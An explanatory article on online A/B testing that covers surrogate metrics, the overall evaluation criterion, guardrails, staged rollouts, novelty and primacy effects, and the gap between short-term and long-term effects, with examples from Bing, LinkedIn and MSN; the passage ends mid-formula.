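# Surrogate metrics and the gap between short-term and long-term effects in online experiments

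## How online experiments decide what is released

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users of a website or app to the current version (the control) or a changed one (the treatment) and compares how the two groups behave. The method comes from randomised controlled trials in medicine and agriculture. Companies run A/B tests on page layouts, search and recommendation algorithms, advertisements and the software behind the scenes, usually to decide whether to release the change to everyone. They have good reason not to trust their own judgement, because more than half of ideas fail to bring a meaningful improvement, according to *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022).

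### From random assignment to a decision

A hypothetical news app with ten million users sends one notification every morning, and its makers want to add another in the evening. They hope people will open the app more often, so they count how many days a week each user opens it.

The app's software randomly assigns a million users to the treatment group, which gets the evening notification, and another million to the control group, which does not. Because the assignment is random, the groups should contain about the same mix of keen and occasional readers, and an election or a public holiday affects both alike. Any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce therefore comes from the notification.

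The treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome that the change causes. In symbols, write Yᵢ(1) for the days on which user i would open the app with the evening notification and Yᵢ(0) for the days without it. The treatment effect over n users is

τ = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)].

Nobody can observe the same person using both versions in the same week, so the company estimates the average effect, τ, by subtracting the control group's average from the treatment group's. This works only if one user's behaviour does not depend on which version other users have. That assumption can fail on a social network but is fairly safe for a news app.

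Suppose users in the treatment group open the app on 3.03 days on average and those in the control group on 3.00. The estimated effect is a gain of 0.03 days, or 1%. A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved that figure. If each group has 1,000,000 users and the number of days varies between users with a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error of the difference is √(2.5²/1,000,000 + 2.5²/1,000,000), or about 0.0035. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 0.023 to 0.037 days. If the company repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the company calls the gain statistically significant. The interval accounts only for chance in how users were assigned and how they behaved during that week, not for what they will do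 in six months.

A gain on the overall evaluation criterion (OEC), the single main metric by which a company judges an experiment, is seldom enough to decide whether a change is released. The evening notification might also annoy people, so the makers add a guardrail metric, which a change must not worsen by more than a set margin, regardless of its effect on the OEC. They choose the share of users who switch off all notifications during the week and set the margin at 0.2 percentage points. The share is 2.0% in the control group and 2.1% in the treatment group, and the confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.06 to 0.14 percentage points. The change passes because even the upper end of the interval is within the margin.

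In a guardrail test, the company assumes that the change does harm as large as the margin until it has enough data to rule that out, so a small, noisy experiment fails. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024), from the music service Spotify, combines guardrails with a second check for any statistically significant worsening, however small. The evening notification would fail the second check, because its increase of 0.1 points is small but statistically significant. To choose between these rules, the company therefore has to decide how much harm it will accept, which a statistical test cannot determine.

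Adding metrics also raises the risk of a wrong decision. If the news app had five independent success metrics and a gain on any one were enough for release, testing each at the usual 5% level would give a useless change about a 23% chance of looking like a success. The standard remedy is to test each metric at a stricter level, here 1%. Schultzberg and colleagues show that guardrails need no such correction, since the change has to pass every one of them. But each extra guardrail gives a harmless change another chance to fail through bad luck, so the company needs more users in the experiment to compensate.

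### Releasing in stages

A sensible company releases an untried feature in a staged rollout, giving it to a growing share of users and checking measurements before each increase. A health signal is a measurement the company uses to decide whether to continue, stop or reverse the rollout. The stages for the evening notification might look like this.

| Stage | Who gets the notification | Health signals | Other evidence |
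|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, for two days | 100,000 users, compared with 100,000 controls | Crashes, failed logins, duplicate notifications | Very little: even after a full week the interval for days of use would be ±0.022, almost as large as the effect |
| 10%, for a week | 1,000,000 users, compared with 1,000,000 controls | The same, and users switching off notifications | Days of use up by 0.03 (±0.007); guardrail passed |
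| 100%, permanently | Everyone except a small random group | Crashes, load on the servers | None until months have passed |

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes an example rollout at the transport company Uber with stages of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, each lasting one day. Uber's software continuously monitors three health signals, which are the shares of sessions with a successful login, with an order and with a crash. With an ordinary statistical test, every check is another chance of a false alarm, and someone who checks hourly for a week has 168 of them. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a sequential test, which has wider confidence intervals but controls the overall rate of false alarms however often someone checks.

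The stages were slower at the professional network LinkedIn. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) report in *SQR* that an average experiment there passed through four stages of about six days each. They advise experimenters to spend as little time as possible on the small stages, which are meant to catch damage, and at least a week with 50% of users in the treatment, where measurement is most precise. When a share q of users gets the treatment and the rest serve as control, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)], so the confidence interval is about 2.3 times as wide at 5% as at 50%. Running a small stage for longer does not make up for the lost precision. At LinkedIn, a week at 10% gave a much narrower interval than two weeks at 5%.

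Xu and colleagues also built an algorithm that recommends when to move up a stage, and they replayed it on 484 past experiments. At the 5% stage, it recommended moving up after a single day for 58% of them, and a full week of data would not have overturned any of those recommendations. A day is therefore often long enough to check for damage that appears at once. However, if seven days pass and the data support neither "safe" nor "too risky", the algorithm recommends moving up by default. A guardrail test would instead stop the change until there is evidence that the harm is small. The default is reasonable for crashes and failed logins, but a week without clear signs of harm is almost no evidence that a change is safe from harm that builds over months.

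### What the company learns later

In the last stage, the news app still withholds the evening notification from 100,000 of its original control users. This small group is a holdout, a random group of users from whom a company withholds a change for months or years after others receive it. LinkedIn's holdouts, for instance, might contain 5% of users and usually last more than a month.

The 0.03 days that the makers measured in the test week is the short-run effect, which is the treatment effect during a test of ordinary length, usually days to a few weeks. The long-run effect is the treatment effect after users have had months or years to adapt to a permanent change. Suppose that in the sixth month people with the evening notification open the app on 2.88 days a week and the holdout on 2.90, counting those who have deleted the app as zero. The long-run effect is then −0.02 days, with a confidence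 interval from about −0.036 to −0.004. The notification brought people back for a while but, on balance, drove a few away. These figures are invented and not meant to be typical, and practitioners regard such a reversal of sign as rare. Detecting a long-run effect this small takes a lot of data, since with 100,000 people in the holdout the company can only just distinguish the loss from zero.

The makers based the release decision on days of use in the first week, because they did not yet have data from the sixth month. Days of use served as a proxy metric, a short-term measurement that may give information about a long-term outcome. A company uses a proxy metric as a surrogate when it infers the long-term effect from it.

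### How many tests, and how long

The best recent account of industry practice is *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. It reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical experiment lasts from three days to three months. The duration depends heavily on the product, since a social media platform may need less than a week while a travel site has to wait for people to book. This range of durations is based on practitioners' agreement and published statements, and does not show how many tests are close to either limit. *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (Gupta, Kohavi and colleagues, 2019), which describes an earlier gathering of thirteen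 organisations, reports that most experiments lasted two weeks or less. However, at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more.

One constraint on running more long experiments is traffic, the supply of users available for them. A platform with 10,000 tests a year has roughly 400 under way at any moment if each lasts two weeks, and roughly 5,000 if each lasts six months. Companies can put the same person in many unrelated tests at once, but two tests of notifications would interfere with each other. Even a large company can have too few users to detect the small effects that matter to it. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a shop whose average visitor spends $1.25, with a standard deviation of $6. To detect a 5% change in revenue, the shop needs about 147,000 users in each group. If its annual revenue were $50 billion and a change of 0.02% mattered,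 it would need 9.2 billion users in each group, which is more than the world's population.

Delaying a decision also has drawbacks. If a good feature is tested for six months, most users go without it for that time, and the team cannot confidently build on it. A bad feature does damage for as long as the test runs. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that lowers revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks loses more money than testing it on 50% for two days, and only the shorter test has enough data to detect the loss. Engineers also have to maintain both versions during a test and check every later change against both.

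Even a long experiment may measure long-term effects poorly. Many websites recognise a returning visitor by a cookie, a small file in the browser, and people delete cookies or change devices. Larsen and colleagues cite a loss of 75% of users or more in long experiments for this reason, and some of those people return as apparent newcomers and are placed in the other group. A subtler error arises when users leave because of the treatment. When the search engine Bing showed some people many more advertisements, a number of them soon stopped using it, which biased a later comparison towards people who tolerated the advertisements. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that such faults can affect a long experiment's result more than the change being tested does.

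### Three ways a short test can mislead

A company has to decide on a release before it can observe the outcome it cares about. The workshop's participants all agreed that platforms track their business over quarters and years but decide on releases by extrapolating from much shorter tests. This extrapolation can fail for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

The company may have measured the wrong quantity. Somebody who taps the evening notification, finds nothing of interest and closes the app has added a day of use. If the makers want readers who value the app enough to pay for it, even a year-long test that counts days of use would measure the wrong thing. Retailers face a similar problem. Decrouez, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opportunity Cost with Stock Lifetime Value*, argue that revenue and conversion (the share of visitors who buy) bias decisions at the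 fashion retailer Zalando towards immediate gains. A discount can raise this week's revenue by selling a coat that another customer would have bought at full price next month. Their alternative metric counts the profit Zalando expects from its current stock over the rest of its selling life.

In other cases the metric is right, but the effect changes over time. People may open the evening notification because it is new and then get used to it, or they may need a few weeks to find it useful. Repeated exposure can also change their habits permanently. The first week's estimate may therefore be accurate for that week but not for later ones. A longer test does help in these cases, as does knowing how similar effects have grown or faded before.

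The link between the short-term and long-term measures can also break. Suppose that in the news app's earlier experiments, faster loading and a better choice of articles raised days of use in both the first week and the sixth month, because people came back to an improved app. The evening notification also raises days of use in the first week, but it does so by reminding people that the app exists. One participant in the workshop described a similar case, called "metric gaming", in which a team finds that engagement at 7 days correlates with engagement at 60 days and starts sending a notification every 7 days. If a company knows that its effects usually halve over time, it can still forecast them by halving its estimates. But the news app's company learned that correction from faster pages and better articles, so it has no grounds for applying it to a reminder.

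## The overall evaluation criterion

A company has to choose its overall evaluation criterion (OEC) before deciding how long to run an experiment, because a longer test does not help if it measures the wrong thing. A shop might use a single metric, such as revenue per visitor, while a company with several aims might use a weighted sum of several metrics.

The choice of OEC also influences what people build. *Introduction and Motivation* (2020), the opening chapter of a textbook by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, describes a team of several hundred people at Microsoft's search engine Bing whose task is to raise a single OEC by 2% a year. With that many people working on one number, some will probably find ways to raise it that do nothing for users.

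### What a good OEC requires

An OEC has to be measurable during the test, which rules out the long-term outcome itself. Even a simple count can be inaccurate. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing in which extra code slowed the site slightly whenever someone clicked a search result. Recorded clicks rose, although people were not clicking more. Some browsers often drop the message that records a click when the user moves to another page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to get through.

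The OEC also has to be sensitive, meaning that real improvements of the usual size show up as statistically significant differences. At Bing, successful changes typically improve key metrics by only 0.1% to 1%, according to Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*. A company that can only detect changes of 5% or more will miss nearly all improvements of this size.

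It should be hard to raise the OEC by doing something bad. Profit fails this requirement because a shop can raise its prices, earn more this month and lose customers over the following year. Clicks on a single feature also fail, because a team can easily get more clicks on its button by making it bigger, but often those clicks would otherwise have gone to something else on the page.

Finally, the company needs reason to think that raising the OEC causes its long-term results to improve. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, ask only that the company believe this, and a two-week test could not prove it. A correlation among users is poor evidence. For example, subscribers to Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, but more crashes would not reduce cancellations. Heavy users run into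 more errors and also cancel less often.

When choosing an overall evaluation criterion, companies often start from customer lifetime value, the profit they expect from a customer over the whole relationship. A price rise that drives people away next year looks much less attractive by this measure than by short-term revenue. But a two-week experiment is too short to observe lifetime value, so companies still need a proxy metric.

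### The Bing ranking bug

Bing's top executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise both. Then a bug in an experiment caused Bing to show some people very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%.

People who did not find what they wanted had to search again, which raised the number of queries. The advertisements also looked more relevant next to the poor results, so people clicked on them more. Kohavi and colleagues point out in the 2012 paper that if these numbers were a good guide to Bing's long-term interests, the company should deliberately make its results worse.

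The measurements were accurate, and the users did search more and click on more advertisements. More data or a stricter statistical test would only have made the company more confident in the gain.

Bing could not have distinguished this bug from one of its best ideas by revenue alone. In another experiment, longer ad headlines raised revenue by 12%, enough to set off an automatic alert for suspiciously high revenue. That gain was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. To tell the two apart, Bing has to look at how people use the search engine as well as how much it earns.

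### Splitting queries into their parts

Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of distinct queries in a month into three factors:

queries/month = users/month × sessions/user × queries/session.

A session starts with a query and ends when the person has been inactive for 30 minutes.

Better search results may eventually attract new users to Bing, but an experiment cannot measure this because the company decides in advance what share of users gets each version. If it assigns half to each, the groups will be about the same size regardless of which version is better. A clear difference in size usually means that something in the experiment is broken.

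Sessions per user is a key component of Bing's overall evaluation criterion. It should go up, because people who find what they need are likely to come back with their next question.

Queries per session should usually go down, since someone who finds the answer immediately needs only one query. But people also stop searching when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore want fewer queries per session only if users still complete their task, which is hard to tell from the data. In *Measuring Metrics*, Dmitriev and Wu (2016) give the example of someone who searches for the time in Rome, who can read the answer on the results page and leave without clicking, just like someone who has given up.

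The following invented numbers show how a short test can mislead a company that counts queries.

| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Poor results, first month | 9.8 | 2.3 | 22.5 |
| Poor results, once users have started to leave | 8 | 2.3 | 18.4 |

In the first month, people with poor results make about 13% more queries than people with normal results. Later they make 8% fewer, because they come back less often. Sessions per user fall by 2% in the first month, so that metric reflects the harm from the start, if the experiment is large enough to detect such a small change. It is realistic to assume that poor results have a lasting effect. When a bug in one Bing experiment gave people a very bad experience, their behaviour had not fully recovered three months later.

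A company could combine revenue and sessions per user in one OEC, but the result depends on the weights. Suppose the OEC adds the percentage change in revenue to w times the percentage change in sessions per user. If revenue rises by 30%, as it did with the Bing bug, and sessions fall by 2%, as in the invented example, the OEC changes by 30 − 2w. The bug looks like a success unless w is at least 15, so that a 1% loss of sessions counts as much as a 15% loss of revenue or more. A company can set the weights by judgement or learn them from past experiments, as *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) does.

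Another option is to make revenue the goal and use engagement as a guardrail. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) describes a test of extra links inside advertisements, which had to raise revenue per user without worsening key engagement metrics. The links raised revenue, but engagement fell, probably because the advertisements took up more of the page. The team then reduced the average number of advertisements per query. Revenue still rose by tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users.

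### Why sessions per user needs so many people

Few experiments significantly improve sessions per user, even at Bing. One reason is that people differ enormously in how often they search, which makes the average noisy. Statisticians measure this spread with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. With n users in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a percentage change extends roughly

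1.96 × CV × √(2/n)

to either side of the estimate.

Suppose users average 10 sessions, with a standard deviation of 15, so the CV is 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2% loss in the example above, the company needs about 88,000 users in each group. A successful change at Bing achieves something closer to 0.2%, and detecting an effect that small takes a hundred times as many users, about 8.8 million in each group.

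For many metrics, a company can get a more precise result by running the test longer, because the number of users (n) grows. Running longer hardly improves precision for sessions per user. At Bing, the metric's coefficient of variation (CV) grew about as fast as √n, so the ratio CV/√n changed by less than 10% over 31 days.

Suppose, for example, that each group has a million users after one week and the CV is 1.5, which gives a confidence interval of ±0.42%. After four weeks, each group has 2.25 million users, so √n is 1.5 times as large. But frequent visitors have kept adding sessions, while many of the latecomers have had only one or two, so the standard deviation has grown faster than the mean. The CV has risen to 2.25, also 1.5 times as large, and the interval is still ±0.42%. People who delete their cookies and are counted as new users when they return make this worse.

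In Bing's data, the coefficient of variation (CV) of sessions per user rises as an experiment continues, as one would expect if some people search far more often than others. If everyone searched at random times and at the same average rate, the number of sessions per user would follow a Poisson distribution, which has a CV of 1/√λ, where λ is the expected number of sessions per user. The CV would then fall over time, because λ grows as the experiment continues.

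The company therefore needs more users per day in the experiment, which leaves fewer for competing tests. Extra weeks mainly help reveal effects that take time to appear.

A metric can also be insensitive because most changes do not affect it. A Microsoft blog post, following an analysis by Deng and Shi, divides sensitivity into statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and movement probability, the chance that a change affects the metric at all. Adding users increases power but not movement probability. According to *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024), many experiments fail to significantly change a company's north star metric, the main measure of its long-term success, partly because of low sensitivity.

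If real effects are rare, even a statistically significant gain may be a false alarm. Let π be the share of changes that really improve a metric, α the significance level and 1 − β the power. The probability that a significant result is real is then

(1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)].

With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the probability that a statistically significant result reflects a real effect is 89% if one change in three works, which is about the average Microsoft has reported for its experiments. It falls to 3.1% if only one in 500 works, as with the biggest breakthroughs at Bing. A company that sees an unusually large rise in sessions per user should therefore look for a mistake and repeat the experiment before trusting the result.

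Sessions per user can rise when the experience improves a lot. Some people had accidentally installed malware that filled Bing's pages with extra ads. In an experiment with 3.8 million affected users, Bing blocked the malware for a treatment group. Treated users came back more often and found results faster, and annual revenue rose by several million dollars.

The low sensitivity of sessions per user also matters when a company uses the metric as a guardrail. With a confidence interval of ±0.42%, a real loss of 0.3% would usually not be statistically significant. A finding of no significant harm can therefore just mean that the test was too small.

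### Testing metrics on past experiments

Bing has compared metrics by calculating how each would have performed in past experiments. This only works if someone has decided which of the past changes were good. Dmitriev and Wu describe a collection of more than 100 experiments that Bing staff labelled as positive or negative for users. The person responsible for each experiment reviewed it with a panel of experts, considering user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics. Labels based on the existing metrics alone would have favoured those metrics over any replacement.

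Bing's release decisions could not serve as the labels, because teams run some experiments only to learn how people behave and release some technical changes that users never notice. The panel's labels are better, but they are still judgements, made without a record of what happened to the users over the following years.

Dmitriev and Wu then calculate how often each metric agrees with the labels. If N₊ is the number of experiments in which the metric changes significantly in the same direction as the label, N₋ the number in which it changes significantly in the opposite direction, and N the total number of experiments, then

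label agreement = max(N₊, N₋) / N.

They use the larger of the two numbers because a lower value is better for some metrics, such as page load time.

Sessions per user had the lowest agreement of the common metrics compared, because it rarely changed significantly rather than because it changed in the wrong direction. Among the simple metrics, the share of queries with a click on an ordinary web result did best. Queries per user and clicks on advertisements agreed with the labels better when they fell, so the misleading gains from the ranking bug were part of a wider pattern. System measures such as loading time changed often but predicted value to users poorly.

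Suppose that a company has 100 labelled experiments. Sessions per user changes significantly in six of them, always in the right direction. A click metric changes significantly in 60, in the right direction in 45 and the wrong direction in 15. Label agreement is 0.06 for sessions per user and 0.45 for the click metric, so the click metric looks much better, even though a quarter of its significant changes are in the wrong direction. Dmitriev and Wu also consider a version that subtracts points for disagreement, but they usually omit the penalty because disagreements at Bing tend to have known causes and other metrics reveal them. With a penalty, sessions per user would score higher in this example only if each wrong result counted more than 2.6 times as much as each right one. That weighting might be sensible if wrong results lead the company to release seriously harmful changes.

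*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar tension in a large recommendation system. Across more than 300 experiments, the more sensitive of the 70 metrics compared tended to correlate less closely with the later effect on the north star metric. The north star metric's own early value had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity.

An advantage of their evidence is that it does not depend on a panel's opinion. But "later" here means the last seven days of each experiment, which may be only a few weeks after it started. The estimates are also noisy, and Zito and colleagues acknowledge that correlated real effects are hard to distinguish from correlated random errors. Correlated errors could make the early value of the north star metric in particular look more predictive than it is, if the same unusually active users raise both the early and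 the later measurement.

A company can sometimes improve both sensitivity and agreement by defining a metric more carefully. Bing compared the time until a user's first click with the time until the first "long" click, after which the user stays away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds. A long click is better evidence that the user found something useful. Switching to long clicks nearly doubled the sensitivity and tripled the label agreement, without increasing disagreement.

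Other ways of making a metric more sensitive can introduce new errors. Click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times people see something, is usually more sensitive than the number of clicks because it cannot exceed one. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that moved a group of links higher up the home page of the website MSN. Clicks on the links rose by 74%, but their click-through rate fell by 40% because the number of times people saw them rose by 200%. The lower rate made the change look like a failure, but revenue went up and the click-through rate for the whole page stayed about the same, so the team concluded that the change was good.

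A company can also make its product worse on purpose and check which metrics change in the right direction, as Bing has done with its search results. This gives a clearer answer than a panel's judgement, at least for that kind of harm, but some people have to be given a worse product. Zito and colleagues note that neither approach is easy to apply to a large number of experiments.

### When people return to something that harms them

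Customer lifetime value measures what a customer is worth to the company, which can differ from what the product is worth to the customer. Suppose the news app's evening notification contains the most alarming story of the day, and people respond by opening the app more often, seeing more advertisements and keeping their subscriptions. The notification would do well on both return visits and lifetime value, even if those people also slept worse and wished they read less news.

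Defenders of these metrics can reply that there is usually little conflict between serving users and keeping them, because people show what they value by what they come back to. Users have tried the product, know their own needs better than the company does and can leave if they are unhappy. Dmitriev and Wu report that Bing treats satisfaction as a long-term objective in its own right. They expect happier users to search more, which should increase Bing's market share and advertising revenue.

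There is a good argument for judging a search engine by sessions per user. Dmitriev and Wu assume that a person's need to search the web stays about the same, so an extra session at Bing usually replaces a search with a competitor. Trying the competitor takes a few seconds, and people can often tell quickly whether they have found what they wanted. If they still choose Bing more often, they probably prefer it.

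The argument is weaker when people return out of habit. Someone who opens an app whenever they have a spare moment may not be deciding each time that it is worth opening, and might keep returning for months after it has stopped being useful.

People may also return because they have no good alternative. Employees have to use the software their employer chose, and someone who leaves a social network may lose touch with friends who stay. If the product gets worse, these people will be less satisfied but may use it just as much, so sessions per user would hardly change and the company could miss the harm.

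Dependence is more dangerous because the harm can bring people back. A gambler may return to try to win back lost money, and then lose more. If a change to a gambling app makes this more common, visits and lifetime value may both rise as users become worse off. An OEC based on return visits would score the harmful version higher. Bing's assumption that users' needs stay constant fails here because the product increases the need that brings them back.

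A longer test would not solve this problem, since people can remain dependent for years. The company needs separate evidence about how users are doing. It could ask random samples of the treatment and control groups whether they want to use the product less, or offer both groups an easy way to limit their use and count how many accept. But many people ignore surveys, and someone who is dependent may not recognise or admit it. For a gambling app, the company would also need to look at how much money people lose and whether they can afford it.

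## Novelty, primacy and user learning

Even with a well-chosen metric, the effect a company measures in the first week may not last, because people respond differently to a product once they are used to it. A novelty effect is an initial response to something new that fades as it becomes familiar. For example, people click a new button to see what it does, and many never need it again. A primacy effect is an initial disadvantage of a change that shrinks as users unlearn old habits. When a website rearranges its menus, regular visitors are slower for a while because they look for everything in its old place. User learning is a lasting change in behaviour caused by repeated exposure to a treatment. For instance, people who see many useless ads may stop looking at ads altogether.

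*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) instead treats novelty and primacy as the main forms of user learning. But the distinction between novelty and learning matters when a company withdraws a change. Someone who was only curious about a button goes back to their usual behavior at once, whereas someone who has learned to ignore ads will probably keep ignoring them for a while, even if the ads improve.

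### Two early gains at MSN

In one experiment, the Hotmail link on MSN's home page opened the email service in a separate tab or window. The change had a strong novelty effect. Kohavi and colleagues suspect that people were surprised by the new tab and tried the link several times.

Part of the measured gain was a recording error. MSN recorded a larger share of clicks because its page stayed open behind the new tab. The Bing test with the extra code had a similar error. In browsers other than Internet Explorer, the error explained most of the increase, but it should be about as large every day, so it does not explain why an effect would fade. The long-run effect was still positive, and MSN kept the new link.

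A later experiment on the same page replaced a button for the webmail site Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. The gain shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people clicked because they expected their webmail, then tried the neighbouring button to see whether it had changed too. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying more users.

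The effects of both changes faded, but one change was an improvement and the other a nuisance. A company that sees an effect fade therefore knows that its first estimate was too high, but it has to find out why before it can judge the change.

### Effects that change although users do not

A treatment effect can also grow or shrink even if users aren't getting used to the change. Random assignment cancels out seasonal variation that affects both groups equally, but it doesn't remove seasonal variation in how well the change itself works. The news app's evening notification might add 0.05 days of use a week during an election campaign and 0.01 afterwards, which would look like a novelty effect. Effects can also vary within a week. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, report that some changes at LinkedIn had different effects at weekends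 and on weekdays. When such an experiment started at a weekend, its daily results closely resembled a novelty effect.

A treatment that pulls demand forward causes a gain followed by a loss. If a reminder in the news app persuades subscribers to renew a month early, renewals rise above the control group's in March and fall below them in April, because those subscribers have already renewed. A pure novelty effect would fade to zero without turning negative. The company can add up each group's renewals over both months. If the totals are the same, the reminder only changed when people renewed.

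The average effect also changes when the mix of users does. Frequent visitors tend to enter an experiment in the first few days, and occasional visitors arrive later. Suppose a change raises use by 5% among frequent visitors and by 1% among everyone else. If frequent visitors account for 80% of use at first and 40% later, the average effect falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though the effect on each user stays the same.

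Sometimes the treatment itself changes which users remain in the experiment. LinkedIn tested a better job recommendation method on members whom a separate algorithm had classified as not actively looking for work. The new recommendations led members to view more job pages, so the algorithm reclassified some of them as active job seekers and they dropped out of the experiment. The treatment group therefore lost some of the members who had responded best.

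Chen and colleagues also found a purely arithmetical cause, which they call the trigger-day effect. LinkedIn includes people in an experiment from the first day they encounter the changed feature, and then counts all their activity, even on days when they do not encounter it again. The cumulative effect after k days is

w × (effect on days with the feature) + (1 − w) × (effect on other days),

where w is the share of the control group's activity that falls on days with the feature. On the first day, w is 1, because everyone in the sample has just encountered the feature. If people encounter it with probability p each day and are equally active on all days, then

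w = p / [1 − (1 − p)^k].

Suppose that p is 0.2 and that the feature raises activity by 10% on the days people encounter it and has no effect on other days. The cumulative effect is 10% after one day, 2.5% after a week and eventually 2%. It falls steeply even though people's response to the feature never changes.

### Trends that are only noise

Most suspected novelty and primacy effects are statistical artefacts, according to Kohavi and colleagues. They show a graph from an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version, so the true effect was zero throughout. The estimated effect still started well below zero and climbed steadily for four days, and a straight line through the points would have crossed zero the next day. In an experiment on a new feature, the same trend could be mistaken for users starting to like it.

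The illusion arises because such graphs usually show the cumulative estimate, which combines all the data up to each day. Suppose that the same number of people arrive every day and each visits once. If one day's data give an estimate with a standard error of s, then t days of data give a standard error of s/√t. After 21 days, the 95% bounds around zero are

±1.96 × s/√21 ≈ ±0.43s.

The day 1 estimate has a standard error of s, so it often falls outside these narrow bounds. A normally distributed estimate has a 67% probability of being more than 0.43 standard errors from zero. The day 2 estimate still has a 55% probability of falling outside the same bounds. Someone who compares an early result with the final results of older experiments will therefore often think the new feature is unusually good or bad.

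The random error of the first day also stays in the cumulative estimate, but its weight falls as more data arrive. If the estimate is −0.6% on day 1 and the true effect is zero, the estimate will average −0.3% on day 2, −0.2% on day 3 and −0.15% on day 4. A team that extended a straight line through the first two days would expect a gain of 0.3% by day 4.

Plotting each day's effect separately removes most of the illusion, because a bad first day no longer affects the later points, but it also makes each point much noisier. Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which novelty or primacy turned a significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction, and they see little value in extending a test that is significantly negative after two weeks. This is sensible advice for a team hoping that users will come to like a bad feature, but a company that always stops its tests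 after two weeks cannot detect user learning that takes months.

### When the effect outlasts the treatment

If people have learned something from a treatment, they should still behave differently after it ends. Bing discovered such carryover effects because it reused the same groups of users in successive experiments. In one case, it compared two untreated groups for 7 days, treated one of them for 47 days, and then watched both for more than three weeks after the treatment ended. The difference in sessions per user lasted until about the third week of that final period. The Bing bug mentioned earlier also had a carryover effect, which lasted three months.

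Carryover from one experiment can cause errors in the next. Bing noticed this when an experiment appeared to change metrics unrelated to the feature, and many of these effects disappeared when the team repeated the experiment. To avoid carryover, experimenters can shuffle users into new groups before each experiment. Bing can also compare the new groups using data from the previous few days, when neither had the new treatment. If a key metric already differs with a p-value below about 0.2, Bing shuffles the users again. The drawback of shuffling is that experiments can no longer share a control group.

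Carryover can also distort a staged rollout, because people who received the feature in an early stage often keep it in the next. When LinkedIn improved the algorithm that suggests people a member may know, treated members came back more often. After the first stage, LinkedIn therefore counted more treated users than planned. Counting users from the start of the experiment removes this imbalance. Chen and colleagues say that few treatments are strong enough to cause such an imbalance.

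### Detecting novelty and primacy in an ordinary test

A simple way to check for novelty and primacy effects is to compare new users with existing ones. New users have no habits to unlearn, and the changed feature is no newer to them than the rest of the product. Suppose a redesigned menu lowers use by 2% among existing users but raises it by 1% among new ones. A company would expect this pattern if existing users were still looking for things in their old places.

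But there are other possible explanations. New users may be younger, less committed or better served by the new menu. There are usually fewer of them, so the estimate is less precise, and some who appear new are old users who have deleted their cookies. Experimenters also can't tell from new users' first week how they will behave after months of exposure. As an alternative, Kohavi and colleagues suggest discarding the first week of data, because the effect usually settles after that.

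LinkedIn looks for novelty effects automatically. Its software computes a separate effect for each of the first seven days and fits them to a curve such as

effect on day t = b₀ + b₁/t^0.35 + b₂/t².

The last term describes an early spike that loses 98% of its initial size by day 7. The middle term describes a gradual decline, losing only half its size in that time. Chen and colleagues chose these shapes after studying trends in thousands of experiments.

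The software reports a novelty effect if three conditions hold:

- the curve explains at least 80% of the variation between the daily effects;
- it rises or falls throughout;
- the largest and smallest daily effects differ significantly at a strict level, such as 0.5%.

The last condition is less strict than it sounds. Because it compares the largest and smallest estimates, seven independent estimates with no real trend would meet it between 5% and 10% of the time. The other two conditions help screen out these false alarms.

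The method found many novelty effects that the experimenters had not expected. Notifications, major redesigns and recommendation algorithms with few items to recommend were especially prone to them. But the curve does not show how large a novelty effect is, because some of each day's users are seeing the feature for the first time and others have seen it often. The curve is also not a good basis for a forecast, because its middle term would still have 16% of its initial size after six months, so the predicted long-run effect depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape.

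To measure the novelty effect, Chen and colleagues recommend giving the feature to half the treatment group first, waiting until its effect is stable, and then giving it to the other half. The difference between the halves is the novelty effect. This requires the company to plan for novelty before the experiment starts.

### The difference-in-differences estimator

Sadeghi and colleagues estimate learning from an ordinary A/B test without adding any groups. Let T₁ and C₁ be the averages of the treatment and control groups in the first period, and Tₜ and Cₜ their averages in period t. The learned effect by period t is

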